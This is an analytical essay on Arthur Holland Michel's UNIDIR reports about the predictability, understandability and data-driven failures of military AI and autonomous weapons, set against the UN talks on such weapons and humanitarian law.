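# Arthur Holland Michel's research on predictability and understandability in military AI

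## The author, the UN talks on autonomous weapons and the law behind them

Arthur Holland Michel is a journalist and researcher who writes about drones, surveillance and military artificial intelligence. He wrote two reports for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on how far people can foresee and understand what an AI system will do in war. The first, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), discusses what it means to call such a system predictable or understandable. The second, *Known Unknowns* (2021), describes how bad or unfamiliar data makes autonomous systems fail.

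Both reports are mainly about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Much of the analysis also applies to decision-support systems, software that analyses data and gives assessments or recommendations to a human, who makes the decision. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, and Holland Michel wrote with those talks in mind.

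### Holland Michel and UNIDIR

Holland Michel was born in Peru, according to Just Security's author page *Arthur Holland Michel*. He came to military AI through his work on drones. He helped found the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College in New York and co-directed it from 2012 to 2020. His first book, *Eyes in the Sky* (2019), is a history of Gorgon Stare, a Pentagon system of airborne cameras that can watch a city-sized area at once. He then joined UNIDIR as an associate researcher while holding a senior fellowship at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. He has since left both posts. The Carnegie Council's profile *Arthur Holland Michel* lists him as a former fellow and mentions later research with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the London think tank Chatham House. He still works as a journalist. The most recent article on MIT Technology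 Review Italia's page *Arthur Holland Michel*, from January 2026, covers the role of drones in Europe's plans for future wars.

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations, based in Geneva and funded by voluntary contributions. It lists the governments of Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland, together with Microsoft, as the sponsors of *Known Unknowns*. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) reports that the same five supported the institute's Security and Technology Programme, where Holland Michel worked. At least two of these governments had their own aims in the UN talks. Germany wanted a political declaration without legal force, and the Netherlands wanted states to be more open about how they review new weapons. The institute's publications state that the views in them are those of the individual authors and do not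 necessarily reflect those of the UN, UNIDIR or the sponsors. Holland Michel's conclusions are therefore expert advice that states do not have to follow.

### The Group of Governmental Experts

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its member states held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017. Any member state may attend, and so may observer states, international organisations and campaign groups. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain that states deliberately gave the group a broad and exploratory mandate because they still disagreed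 about what the problem was after three years of informal talks. In 2019 the agenda covered the challenges to international humanitarian law, the characteristics of the weapons, the human role in using force, possible military applications, and whether and how states should respond.

The group adopts a text only if no state objects. A practical argument for this rule is that it keeps the countries building autonomous weapons in the talks. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so one without those countries would achieve little. But the rule also lets any one state block a sentence. In August 2019 most delegations spoke of "human control" over weapons, as they had for years. The United States insisted that the phrase not stand alone in the group's final report, and it was removed despite complaints from Brazil and Costa Rica. *CCW Report*, a newsletter by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament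 group that follows the meetings and favours a ban, listed France, Russia and the United Kingdom among the objectors too. The American and Australian delegations argued, among other things, that people could read "control" in different and even contradictory ways, and the United States preferred "human judgement".

By 2020 the group had agreed only on a short list of guiding principles. It drew up ten "possible" principles in 2018. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on human–machine interaction, and the convention's member states adopted all eleven that November. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. Under the principles, humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, across a weapon's whole life cycle, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Weapons must operate within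 a responsible chain of human command, and risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment.

Under the added principle, the interaction between human and machine should ensure compliance with the law, and its form and amount should depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. The ICRC (2019) welcomed the principle. Article 36 (2019), a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, thought it useful "only as a placeholder", because it lists factors that might matter but gives no guidance on how to secure human control. None of the eleven principles contains the words "predictable" or "understandable".

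States still disagreed widely on what should follow. Many wanted a binding treaty, while Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States held that existing law was enough. The group gave itself until 2021 to produce recommendations, but the talks have continued well past that date.

### Four legal duties that depend on foresight

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including the protection of civilians. The dispute over autonomous weapons is largely about four of the duties this law imposes.

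Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target and an area, rather than a particular object as a gunner firing at a tank does, and the software determines which objects in the area fit the type. To obey the rule, that person has to know beforehand what the software will treat as a target. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 with drones that no operator was controlling. Their developers had trained them to find fuel canisters, and there were canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside three people running for shelter, killing them. Moffett argues that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime in itself. Anyone who knew how the developers had trained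 the drones could have foreseen that they would not distinguish military fuel from civilian fuel, but the navigation error was much harder to foresee in detail.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. Destroying an ammunition truck as it drives through a town may be lawful on an empty road but unlawful outside a full school. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon after the truck without knowing where the weapon will strike cannot weigh the expected harm against the expected advantage for the actual attack.

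The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets and spare civilians. An officer might, for example, delay a strike on a bridge until market traffic has cleared. With an autonomous weapon, most precautions come before launch. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), several delegations pointed to limits on how long the weapon operates, how far it ranges and which functions run without a human. Setting such limits sensibly requires some idea of where and when the weapon is likely to go wrong.

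Legal review comes much earlier. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Suppose a defence ministry wants a drone that circles over an area until it detects an armoured vehicle and then dives into it. The manufacturer has tested it over open desert, but the army means to use it in cities, so the ministry's lawyers have to judge whether the desert results will hold there. Spazian and her co-authors say a proper review of an autonomous weapon would anticipate its performance in the places and roles the military has in mind, model the ways it could fail and the effects of each failure, check that the training and testing environments closely match the operational ones, and evaluate whether the humans involved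 could reliably anticipate problems or respond to them. They add that existing test methods need a significant overhaul before such a review is possible. States also run these reviews privately and at their own discretion, so, as Austria objected in 2019, the reviews do not build up any international standard.

None of these duties requires perfect foresight. Artillery crews sometimes miss, and the law judges commanders on what they could reasonably expect at the time. Some delegations at the GGE made the related point that many weapons already in service can't be supervised once they are operating. An artillery crew can't call back a shell, for example, but it chooses the aim point and has tables showing how far shells scatter around it. Users of an autonomous weapon must also predict what aim point the weapon will choose.

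Russia and the United States argued in 2019 that autonomy could improve compliance, for instance by making attacks more precise. A more accurate weapon would make all four duties easier to meet, but most states doubted that the weapons would perform as expected in complex environments. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticizes the common objection that such weapons cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians for treating reliability as a simple quantity that is easy to derive. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to claims that such a weapon is reliable enough. Either claim needs evidence about how the weapon behaves in particular conditions, and machine learning makes that evidence harder to get.

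### Machine learning and the black box

Machine learning is a way of making software in which engineers supply examples instead of writing out rules. To build an army a program that finds tanks in drone footage, engineers collect thousands of pictures and label the ones that contain a tank. They feed the labeled pictures into a neural network, a long series of simple calculations governed by a very large number of adjustable values called weights. At first, the network's answers are no better than guesses. After each batch of pictures, a training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors, and after enough rounds the network labels most of the pictures correctly.

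The engineers then test the network on labelled pictures that they kept out of training and count the mistakes. If it gets 970 out of 1,000 right, they can report 97% accuracy, but that figure holds for pictures like those thousand, and they can't use it to predict which picture the network will get wrong next. In deployment the network works on live footage that nobody has labelled, so people may discover a mistake only through its consequences. UNIDIR (2021), summarising its earlier paper on the subject, points out that an algorithm needs data both for training and for every decision it makes afterwards. Some systems also keep adjusting their weights in the field, so the version in use is no longer the one the engineers tested. GGE delegates have asked whether lawyers would have to review such a weapon again each time it changed.

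In a conventional program, a reviewer can find a rule such as "if the object is longer than six metres and has tracks, report a tank". A trained network contains no such rule, because what it has learned is spread across its weights. People therefore call it a black box, although the developer can print out every weight. A commander or a lawyer cannot tell from a list of several million numbers what the network is responding to. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood in muddy fields, the network may have learned to respond partly to mud. Test pictures from the same fields would not expose the problem, but a picture of a tractor in a muddy farmyard might.

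Researchers in explainable AI try to make such systems intelligible to the people who rely on them, and the philosopher Wood (2024) discusses the field's use in the military. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still listed the black-box nature of AI among the technological risks of military use, along with poor, scarce or biased data that may lead to unpredictable outcomes and violations of international law. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) lists ten open questions, the first of which is whether an AI process can count as discriminating, in the legal sense of distinction, when nobody can explain its outcome.

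### Two words without an agreed meaning

Delegates in Geneva had recognized many of these issues by 2019. The chair's summary from that November notes that reliability and predictability need to be verified through testing, and that systems that keep learning are particularly unpredictable. It also mentions that the black-box nature of machine learning is a challenge for compliance with the law, and includes the view that operators and commanders need a sufficient understanding of their machines and the algorithms behind them. The chair put all of these points in the part of the summary for matters on which the group had not reached consensus. The summary doesn't define predictability or indicate how much understanding would be "sufficient", or for whom.

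The gap meant that one state could call a weapon predictable because it had scored well in trials, while another could call the same weapon unpredictable because nobody could tell which vehicle it would strike first. Both would be right in their own sense of the word, so a rule requiring predictable weapons would not have settled the dispute. The terms also overlap with related ones. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, treats explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as dimensions of transparency, a term that itself has various meanings in international debates.

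UNIDIR published *The Black Box, Unlocked* on 22 September 2020, during a week of GGE meetings in Geneva. The next day it held an online briefing, *Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, by Holland Michel and the computer scientist Pascale Fung. In its announcement, *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR described "significant ambiguity" over what predictability and understandability mean for an intelligent system, and said it was unclear how to measure or enforce an appropriate level of either, although both were widely considered vital. *The Black Box, Unlocked* closes with five proposals, the first of which is that states adopt a common taxonomy. Holland Michel's own taxonomy starts by separating three things that the word "predictability" had covered: whether a system performs as it did in testing, whether people can anticipate its individual actions on a mission, and whether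 they can anticipate the outcome of using it.

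## What it means for a military AI system to be predictable and understandable

UNIDIR summarises the premise of *The Black Box, Unlocked* in roughly these terms: an AI system should do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can understand. Predictability concerns what a system will do, and understandability why it does it.

### Three kinds of predictability

Holland Michel uses "technical predictability" to mean the degree to which a system performs a task as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. A tank detector that found 97% of the tanks in trials over farmland and finds about 97% when deployed is technically predictable. If it finds only 70% after the first snowfall, it isn't technically predictable, at least in snow.

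Operational predictability is the extent to which people can anticipate an autonomous system's individual actions on a mission. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. The drone may rarely fail and may perform just as it did in trials, but the people who send it in don't know what the tunnels contain, so they can't know which turns it will take. He argues that every autonomous system is unpredictable in this sense to some degree, because people build such systems for situations they can't foresee.

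Predictability of effects is how well people can anticipate the outcome of using a given system on a given mission in a given environment. The tunnel drone's outcome is easy to anticipate, since its crew can expect a map whichever route it takes. An armed drone's is harder to anticipate because it depends on what the drone encounters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone attacks 95% of the army trucks it detects and 2% of the buses. If it is technically predictable, those rates will hold in the field. On a road where one vehicle in ten is a bus, the chance that the next vehicle is a bus that the drone attacks is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. On market day, when half the vehicles are buses, the chance rises to 1%. To anticipate the drone's actions, a commander has to know how it responds to each kind of vehicle and which vehicles it will meet. To anticipate the effects, the commander must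 also know who is on board and who is standing nearby.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, objects to the tunnel example. He argues that nobody can predict exactly what a soldier will do in an unknown tunnel either, or what a fully deterministic program will do when its inputs are unknown. He prefers to ask whether people can predict what a system will do given particular inputs. He is right that operational unpredictability is not unique to AI, but a commander weighing harm to civilians has to forecast the inputs as well. In the bus example, the risk rose fivefold even though the drone's response to each vehicle never changed.

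### Why a reliable system can be unpredictable

Reliability is how rarely a system fails. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes it from predictability because a failure can be predictable.

Suppose two drones each fail in 2 of 100 trials, making both 98% reliable. Drone A fails whenever there is fog, and two of its trials took place in fog. Drone B failed once at noon over open ground and once at dusk near a village, and the engineers can find nothing that the two failures share. An officer can prevent almost all of A's failures by keeping it on the ground in fog, but has no such precaution for B. Over 50 flights, B has about a 64% chance of failing at least once, and nobody can predict on which flight.

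A's score also depends on the weather during its trials. If an army flew both drones daily in a valley with fog on three days in ten, A would fail on 30% of its flights and B on about 2%. A would be more predictable than B but much less reliable.

Machine learning tends to produce systems like B. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) notes that mechanical systems typically fail in repeatable ways, while AI failures can depend on context and are hard to anticipate. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), this is partly because a small change in a neural network's input can drastically change its output, and engineers typically have no formal theory that guarantees how the network will behave.

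### What makes a system harder to predict

How predictable a military AI system is depends on its task and its environment. A close-in weapon system, such as a gun that defends a ship against missiles, identifies threats mainly by speed and heading, so its crew can work out beforehand what it will fire at. Telling a fighter from a farmer involves many more cues, and these change from one village to the next. Similarly, a city presents more untested situations than the open sea does, and more chances for a system to receive bad or unfamiliar data.

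Test results for a self-learning weapon go out of date as the weapon learns, and Spazian and colleagues conclude that lawyers may have to revise their review of it regularly.

The scale and length of a deployment are easy to underrate. An error that occurs once in 10,000 flying hours will probably not appear in 500 hours of trials, but a force that flies 200 drones for ten hours a day would encounter it about every five days. The surroundings also have more time to change after launch when a mission is long.

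Interactions between systems can also make their behavior harder to predict. Ten drones that react to one another form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Hidden interactions among the parts of one system, or among the members of a swarm, can create unintended feedback loops, which Spazian and colleagues think are more likely in systems that rely on machine learning. Engineers can add backup components, but these may make the whole system more complex or encourage operators to rely on it too much.

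### Understandability depends on the person

Holland Michel defines understandability as how well a particular person can grasp how a system works and why it acts as it does. He preferred the word to "explainability", the usual term among engineers. Branka Marijan writes in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that he thought it broader because it covers the person's capacity to understand as well as the software's technical qualities. It also avoids suggesting that the machine is an agent explaining itself.

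A system can therefore be understandable to one person and opaque to another. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly follows the researcher Jenna Burrell in distinguishing systems that are opaque in principle, to everybody, from those that are opaque only in practice, to users who lack the skills to examine them. A large neural network may be opaque in principle. A targeting program of 50,000 hand-written lines is opaque only in practice, since its programmers can follow it even though a corporal can't.

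How well an operator understands a system depends on more than expertise. An engineer who could explain every alert from one drone at a desk may understand very little while supervising twelve drones under fire. The interface affects how much an operator can take in, and experience helps them recognise an odd result. Trust also matters, because operators who trust a system blindly stop checking it, and those who dismiss it never learn when it is right. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* reports that militaries have seen both blind trust and dismissal with earlier automation, depending on how they presented the system and what feedback it gave.

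In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. They made this mistake even though experts could, in principle, explain how the ship's Aegis combat system worked. Wood attributes the disaster to failures between people and machine and between combat units, and quotes an earlier account that blamed overconfidence in the system and a poor interface.

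### Before, during and after use

Before a military fields a system, its engineers and lawyers have to judge whether the test results will hold elsewhere. For this they need technical predictability above all, but they also need to understand the system. If they know that a tank detector responds partly to mud, they can foresee trouble in a dry season that their trials didn't cover. Spazian, Holland Michel and colleagues wrote in 2021 that any precise assessment of this kind depends on high degrees of predictability and understandability, and that how to achieve and measure them was still an open technical problem.

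During use, a commander deciding whether to launch a weapon needs to foresee its effects. An operator who supervises the weapon after launch needs some idea of what it will do next, or they won't be able to tell a dangerous action from a normal one. They also need to understand the system within seconds. Marijan cites a distinction by the US National Academies between "display transparency", which shows what a system is doing in real time, and explainability, which provides the reasoning behind an action afterwards.

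After a military AI system is used, investigators have to establish why it behaved as it did and why that behaviour had the effects it did. They must also decide whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated those effects, took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm and followed the law. To do this, investigators need to understand the system and have a record of what people could have predicted at the time. Such duties may be more demanding for users of autonomous weapons than for users of conventional ones. In a summary of UNIDIR's earlier work, Spazian and colleagues warn that requiring people to understand and anticipate such complex systems may increase their responsibility for what the weapons do.

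### How much is enough

How predictable and understandable a system must be depends on its mission, the adversary and the form of human control. An army can tolerate a mapping drone that takes odd routes through an empty tunnel, but not an armed drone that does so over a town. The adversary matters because an enemy has an incentive to create conditions the system wasn't trained for. If an operator can watch a weapon and call it off, some unpredictability is acceptable, as long as the operator can understand the display quickly enough to act. A weapon that flies without a radio link can't be called off, so people must rely on what they could foresee at launch.

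This makes a universal threshold hard to set. A rule that a system must perform within two percentage points of its test results would be too strict for the mapping drone and might be far too loose for a weapon over a crowded street. An understandability score would have to rate a person and a system together, and it would change when the person was tired or the software was new. The ICRC's later proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons has the same difficulty, since states would have to agree on how much unpredictability is unacceptable.

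Holland Michel's five recommendations, as *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* lists them, are mostly a programme for finding out:

1. Adopt a common taxonomy and framing of the two qualities.
2. Explore civilian initiatives on understandable and predictable AI.
3. Study the factors that determine the appropriate level of each quality.
4. Develop standardised metrics for grading them.
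5. Assess whether training and testing regimes can give people a robust understanding of AI and account for its unpredictability.

The call for standardised metrics seems to conflict with the view, which Holland Michel and his co-authors repeated in 2021, that neither predictability nor understandability is static or universally measurable. The two are compatible if a metric covers a stated task, setting and type of user, as a crash-test rating covers a stated speed. Progress was slow, and at a September 2021 event where Holland Michel spoke, UNIDIR (2021) was still asking what would count as "sufficient" and how to measure it.

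### The dispute over explainable weapons

Wood mainly objects to the demand for explainable AI, which the ICRC and the US Defense Department have both endorsed. He points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Users of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, need to know when it works and when it doesn't, but they can learn this without being able to explain how it works. He also thinks opacity is harmless in some advanced systems. In trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI pilots beat humans at several aspects of close air combat, and Wood sees little risk of mistaken targets in a fight between jets. He is probably right about a fight between two identified fighters, but the *Vincennes* case shows that a crew can misidentify an aircraft before the fight begins.

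His argument is stronger for weapons that operate without supervision, because nobody is there to read an explanation during the flight. Before launch, a list of every factor that might affect the weapon's choices would be too long to use, and a short list would leave out combinations that matter.

Explanations can also mislead people who do have time to read them. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software produced two heatmaps of a photograph of a dog. One showed which points counted as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other showed which counted as evidence for a transverse flute, but the two looked almost the same. A soldier shown only the husky map would have found it convincing. Fuller explanations might expose such faults, but they take time that soldiers in combat don't have. Wood also fears that militaries will treat explainability as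 a formality and then give systems to people who barely know them. He accepts that explanations help the engineers who design systems and investigate their faults.

He argues that soldiers instead need familiarity. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his dog, Buddy, and knows which of them mean that Buddy is about to eat something dangerous. An animal psychologist might know more about why dogs sniff and still predict Buddy's behaviour less well. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, builds on this comparison and proposes that militaries should train people as "handlers" of opaque systems, much like the soldiers who work with combat dogs. Handlers would join a system while engineers were still training it and would try to trick or break it. In the field they would be responsible for what it did and could refuse to use it, and afterwards they would help find out what went wrong.

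The proposal would address several of the human factors on Holland Michel's list, especially experience and misplaced trust, so it is partly a way to achieve understandability in his sense. But the comparison with dogs is weakest when a handler most needs warning of an error. A nervous dog usually shows it, while a drone about to mistake a tractor for a tank may fly exactly as it did a minute earlier. A software update can also make months of familiarity out of date overnight. Wood notes that AI fails for different reasons than animals do, so handlers would have to look for different cues, and that one error can spread across a whole network of weapons. He also worries about attachment, citing a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. The case for handlers rests on analogy so far, and Wood says only empirical research on actual teams can settle how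 explanations affect them.

In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), West Point professor Scott Sullivan gives a legal reason why familiarity with a system isn't enough. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and a US naval handbook requires combatants to judge honestly, from all the relevant facts available, whether someone is doing so. An officer who has only a system's output doesn't know the facts behind it, and can't verify a target without knowing what information led to its selection. Proportionality is even harder to judge if software has already weighed civilian harm against military advantage, because the commander can't tell how. Sullivan quotes Germany's position that military advantage allows "no abstract calculations".

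Sullivan shows that a commander needs reasons for an attack, but those reasons need not include an account of the network's inner workings. Suppose a decision-support system marks a house as an arms store. A 95% accuracy rate applies equally to every house on the system's list, so it gives no reason to strike this one in particular. Photographs of men unloading crates there would give a reason, and the commander could assess them without knowing the network's weights. For a ship's gun firing at missiles over an empty sea, a good test record may be reason enough. The legal argument is therefore strongest where software picks out particular people or buildings, and a handler's gut feeling would be a poor answer to it.

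*Through a Glass, Darkly* adds that investigators of a possible war crime need some explainability to tell a malfunction from a human decision. Marijan also quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with "traceability", which meant understanding and monitoring the critical parts of the process without following every neuron.

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* whether testing alone could replace explanation. He worries that a system may reach right answers in tests for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. The limits of test statistics support his concern. If a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a failure, its testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, but only if its missions resemble the trials. To judge whether a new place resembles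 the trials, someone has to know which features the system responds to.

Testing can therefore replace explanation when a system does a narrow job in conditions close to those of its trials, but not when an army takes the system somewhere new or investigators have to find out why it killed the wrong people. Boothby accepts that human decision-makers err too, but people can usually identify and learn from a human mistake, which may not be possible with an opaque system. He expects states to require more trustworthiness for graver uses, and complete confidence for a decision to use a nuclear weapon. He thinks commanders may assume that a system their state has issued is lawful within the limits set out in its documents. Most of the duty to understand the system then falls on the testers and lawyers who write those limits.

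## How data makes autonomous systems fail, and why more data is not always the answer

*Known Unknowns* (2021), Holland Michel's second UNIDIR report, covers the failures that testers and lawyers can't write limits for because they don't know about them. Holland Michel argues that an autonomous system will perform as intended only if the data it collects as it operates are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers built and tested it on. Such data are hard to collect in a conflict, so some failures are inevitable, but nobody can anticipate what they will be. He calls these failures "known unknowns".

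### Four kinds of data issue

According to Spazian and colleagues, the most common data issues are incomplete, low-quality, or false data, and discrepancies between the data used in development and the data encountered in deployment.

Data are incomplete when the system does not receive information it needs. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Holland Michel considers a weapon meant only to attack other machines. If it collects incomplete data about a building, it could end up targeting people.

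Dust, smoke and vibration can obscure or damage cameras and radars, so the data that reach the system are of low quality. Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*, an excerpt from a 2021 article in *The Economist*, gives Holland Michel's example of a speck of dust on a sensor. In a particular light, the speck might lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as a military one.

False data often come from an enemy. In a hypothetical example from *Popular Science*, an autonomous scout reads its location from a nearby mobile phone tower. An adversary feeds it the wrong location, and it marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers. Camouflage is a much older form of deception. The *Economist* article points out that soldiers work hard to blend into foliage, whereas pedestrians have no reason to fool a self-driving car.

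The fourth issue, a discrepancy between the training data and the data a system encounters in use, can arise even when nothing is wrong with the data themselves. A weapon trained on pictures of Russian uniforms will be less reliable against Chinese ones, however sharp the image. An automatic check for blurred or missing data would let that image through, so a discrepancy is harder to catch than dust on a lens. The issues also overlap. Fog lowers the quality of a picture and, if the developers trained the system in clear desert air, also makes the picture unlike anything in the training data.

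Some of these errors have already appeared outside war. Popular Science describes an October 2020 presentation in which a military sensor maker demonstrated targeting software that could supposedly tell army vehicles from civilian ones. In the demonstration video, the software put the same target marking on a tree and a person crossing a parking lot. Nobody can say which data issue was responsible without knowing what data the company used to train the software.

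Popular Science also describes two experiments with false data. In one, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked a little more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. In the other, researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition algorithm identified the apple as an iPod. A robot clearing a street of explosives might similarly overlook a booby-trapped bomb with "soccer ball" written on it. The researchers didn't need to break into any software, and insurgents could use the same materials. But these were demonstrations on particular systems in 2021 or earlier, so they don't show how often such tricks would work against a weapon in service.

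### From the sensor to the soldier

An error at any stage, from collecting data to reporting a result, can have what Holland Michel calls "cascading effects". In his example, spoofing or bad data causes a reconnaissance drone to wrongly report that civilians are very unlikely to be in a target area. The soldiers who act on the report might not know it was faulty or have time to check it in a fast-moving fight.

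Suppose forty people are sheltering in a cellar that the drone's heat camera can't see into. The software detects two people in the street and reports a low probability of civilian presence. A staff officer writes "few civilians" in the target file. The commander, who has to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, does so correctly based on that file and orders the strike. The file describes the whole area using only what the camera could see, and it gives the commander no reason to ask about cellars. The drone in this example is unarmed, and a human decides to attack.

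Soldiers can watch for an error that has turned up in testing. If trials show that a camera mistakes trees for civilians, its users will check whether the civilians it detects are really trees. But if an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several clustered radiators for people, and this never happened in a trial, soldiers will have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the attack.

### Why testing cannot rule these failures out

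The battlefield will always be more varied than the data developers use to build and verify a system. The following numbers are invented, not taken from *Known Unknowns*, but they show how much this matters.

Suppose a weapon completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. But an army that flew 20,000 missions in the same conditions might still expect as many as 20 failures.

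The figure also applies only to the conditions of the trials. If 30 of the 3,000 took place in smoke, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 10% for the failure rate in smoke. If none of them included a building full of hot radiators, the trials set no limit for that case. Testers can add trials only for conditions they have thought of, and they can't cover every combination of those. Ten features of a scene, such as the light, the weather and the type of road, with five variants each, make about 9.8 million combinations.

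Existing practice falls short of the demanding testing that *Known Unknowns* calls for. Spazian and colleagues, citing the report, write that current techniques are poorly suited to finding an autonomous system's vulnerabilities, rating how likely they are to matter and measuring the system's reliability. The techniques also can't ensure that operators could respond properly when something goes wrong. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* adds that traditional measures of whether a technology is ready for use don't cover whether the training data were suitable or the test data broad enough.

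### Responsibility for failures nobody could foresee

Spazian and colleagues, again drawing on *Known Unknowns*, describe what they call the "known unknowns" paradox. If the review of a weapon gives a military no specific reason to expect that a certain data issue will cause harm, the military would not have to take that issue into account during a mission or prepare for it. If the issue then led to deaths, nobody could reasonably blame the people involved for having ignored it. Yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may itself be a basis for anticipating harm, even if nobody knows when or how the harm will happen.

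Both ways of resolving the paradox have drawbacks. If people are responsible only for failures they could specifically foresee, a state benefits from weak testing, because nobody is responsible for the faults its testers miss. If knowing in general that systems fail is enough to make users responsible, they become responsible for every malfunction, which is more than the law requires of an artillery crew.

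Users of autonomous weapons have no equivalent of the scatter tables that the crew can use to keep its fire a safe distance from a school. When UNIDIR (2021) announced the report, Holland Michel said that all complex weapons fail but that autonomous systems are unique because "their failure modes are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" overstates the difference, since soldiers also make mistakes that nobody foresaw, though an investigator can at least ask a soldier what he saw and meant to do.

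A commander who can't predict an error can still limit the damage, for example by keeping the weapon away from civilians or keeping its flight short. This suggests a partial answer to the paradox. A court could hold the commander responsible for using a weapon near civilians with no means of containing its errors, without having to show that anyone foresaw the particular error. It would still have to decide how much containment was enough and who should have provided it. Spazian and colleagues note that the responsibility doesn't necessarily lie with a single person or organisation.

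### Better reviews, and repeated ones

The remedies that Spazian and colleagues trace to *Known Unknowns* are mainly better tests and a more thorough legal review before a military fields the weapon. The review would also consider data that an enemy had tampered with.

Restricting where a weapon operates is hard to do well when the system is opaque. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that users may not know what mistakes could occur, or why, and so may be unable to set limits that would prevent them. It compares two systems that wrongly flag a person as armed. One only raises an alert, so a human can look at the video and see that the person has no weapon, while the other has authority to attack without that check.

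In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a later paper for Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) wrote that rigorous regulation would probably depend on a new scheme of "recursive review" that goes beyond the existing process for new weapons. Datasets record the past, he argued, so a system in an open environment will sooner or later meet inputs it can't handle, and test data have the same weakness. He cited OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as evidence, because a large exercise in which testers tried to misuse it showed that they could not anticipate every harm.

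Assessing a weapon repeatedly during deployment could reveal a decline in performance that a single review would miss. Suppose an enemy repaints its trucks and a detector's error rate climbs from 3% to 9% over three months. Reviewers who checked a sample of its decisions each week could notice the change and withdraw the weapon. But they would need to know what the weapon had actually hit, which is often hard to establish in a war. A software update would also make the earlier record less useful. And reviewers would learn of an entirely new kind of failure only after it had happened, perhaps after it had killed someone.

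### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

These categories can be applied to the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) *New York Times* report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. As it tried to reach the station, it crashed into a wall and exploded. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

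The evidence that no human was steering comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drones used in these attacks had cameras but no antennas, and contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could see stored terrain images, which the drone used to stay on course, and code listing the kinds of objects it would attack. Nvidia confirmed the computer model from photographs. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the newspaper's pictures show two other drones, not the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) repeats Kramer's findings, so it is not a second source.

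Of the two things that went wrong, the crash and the choice of target, only the crash looks like a possible data failure. By the Ukrainian account, the developers had trained the drone to recognise propane tanks, and it was heading for a civilian petrol station that had them. Better data would have made it more likely to hit the station, and the fault for that lies with the people who chose the target.

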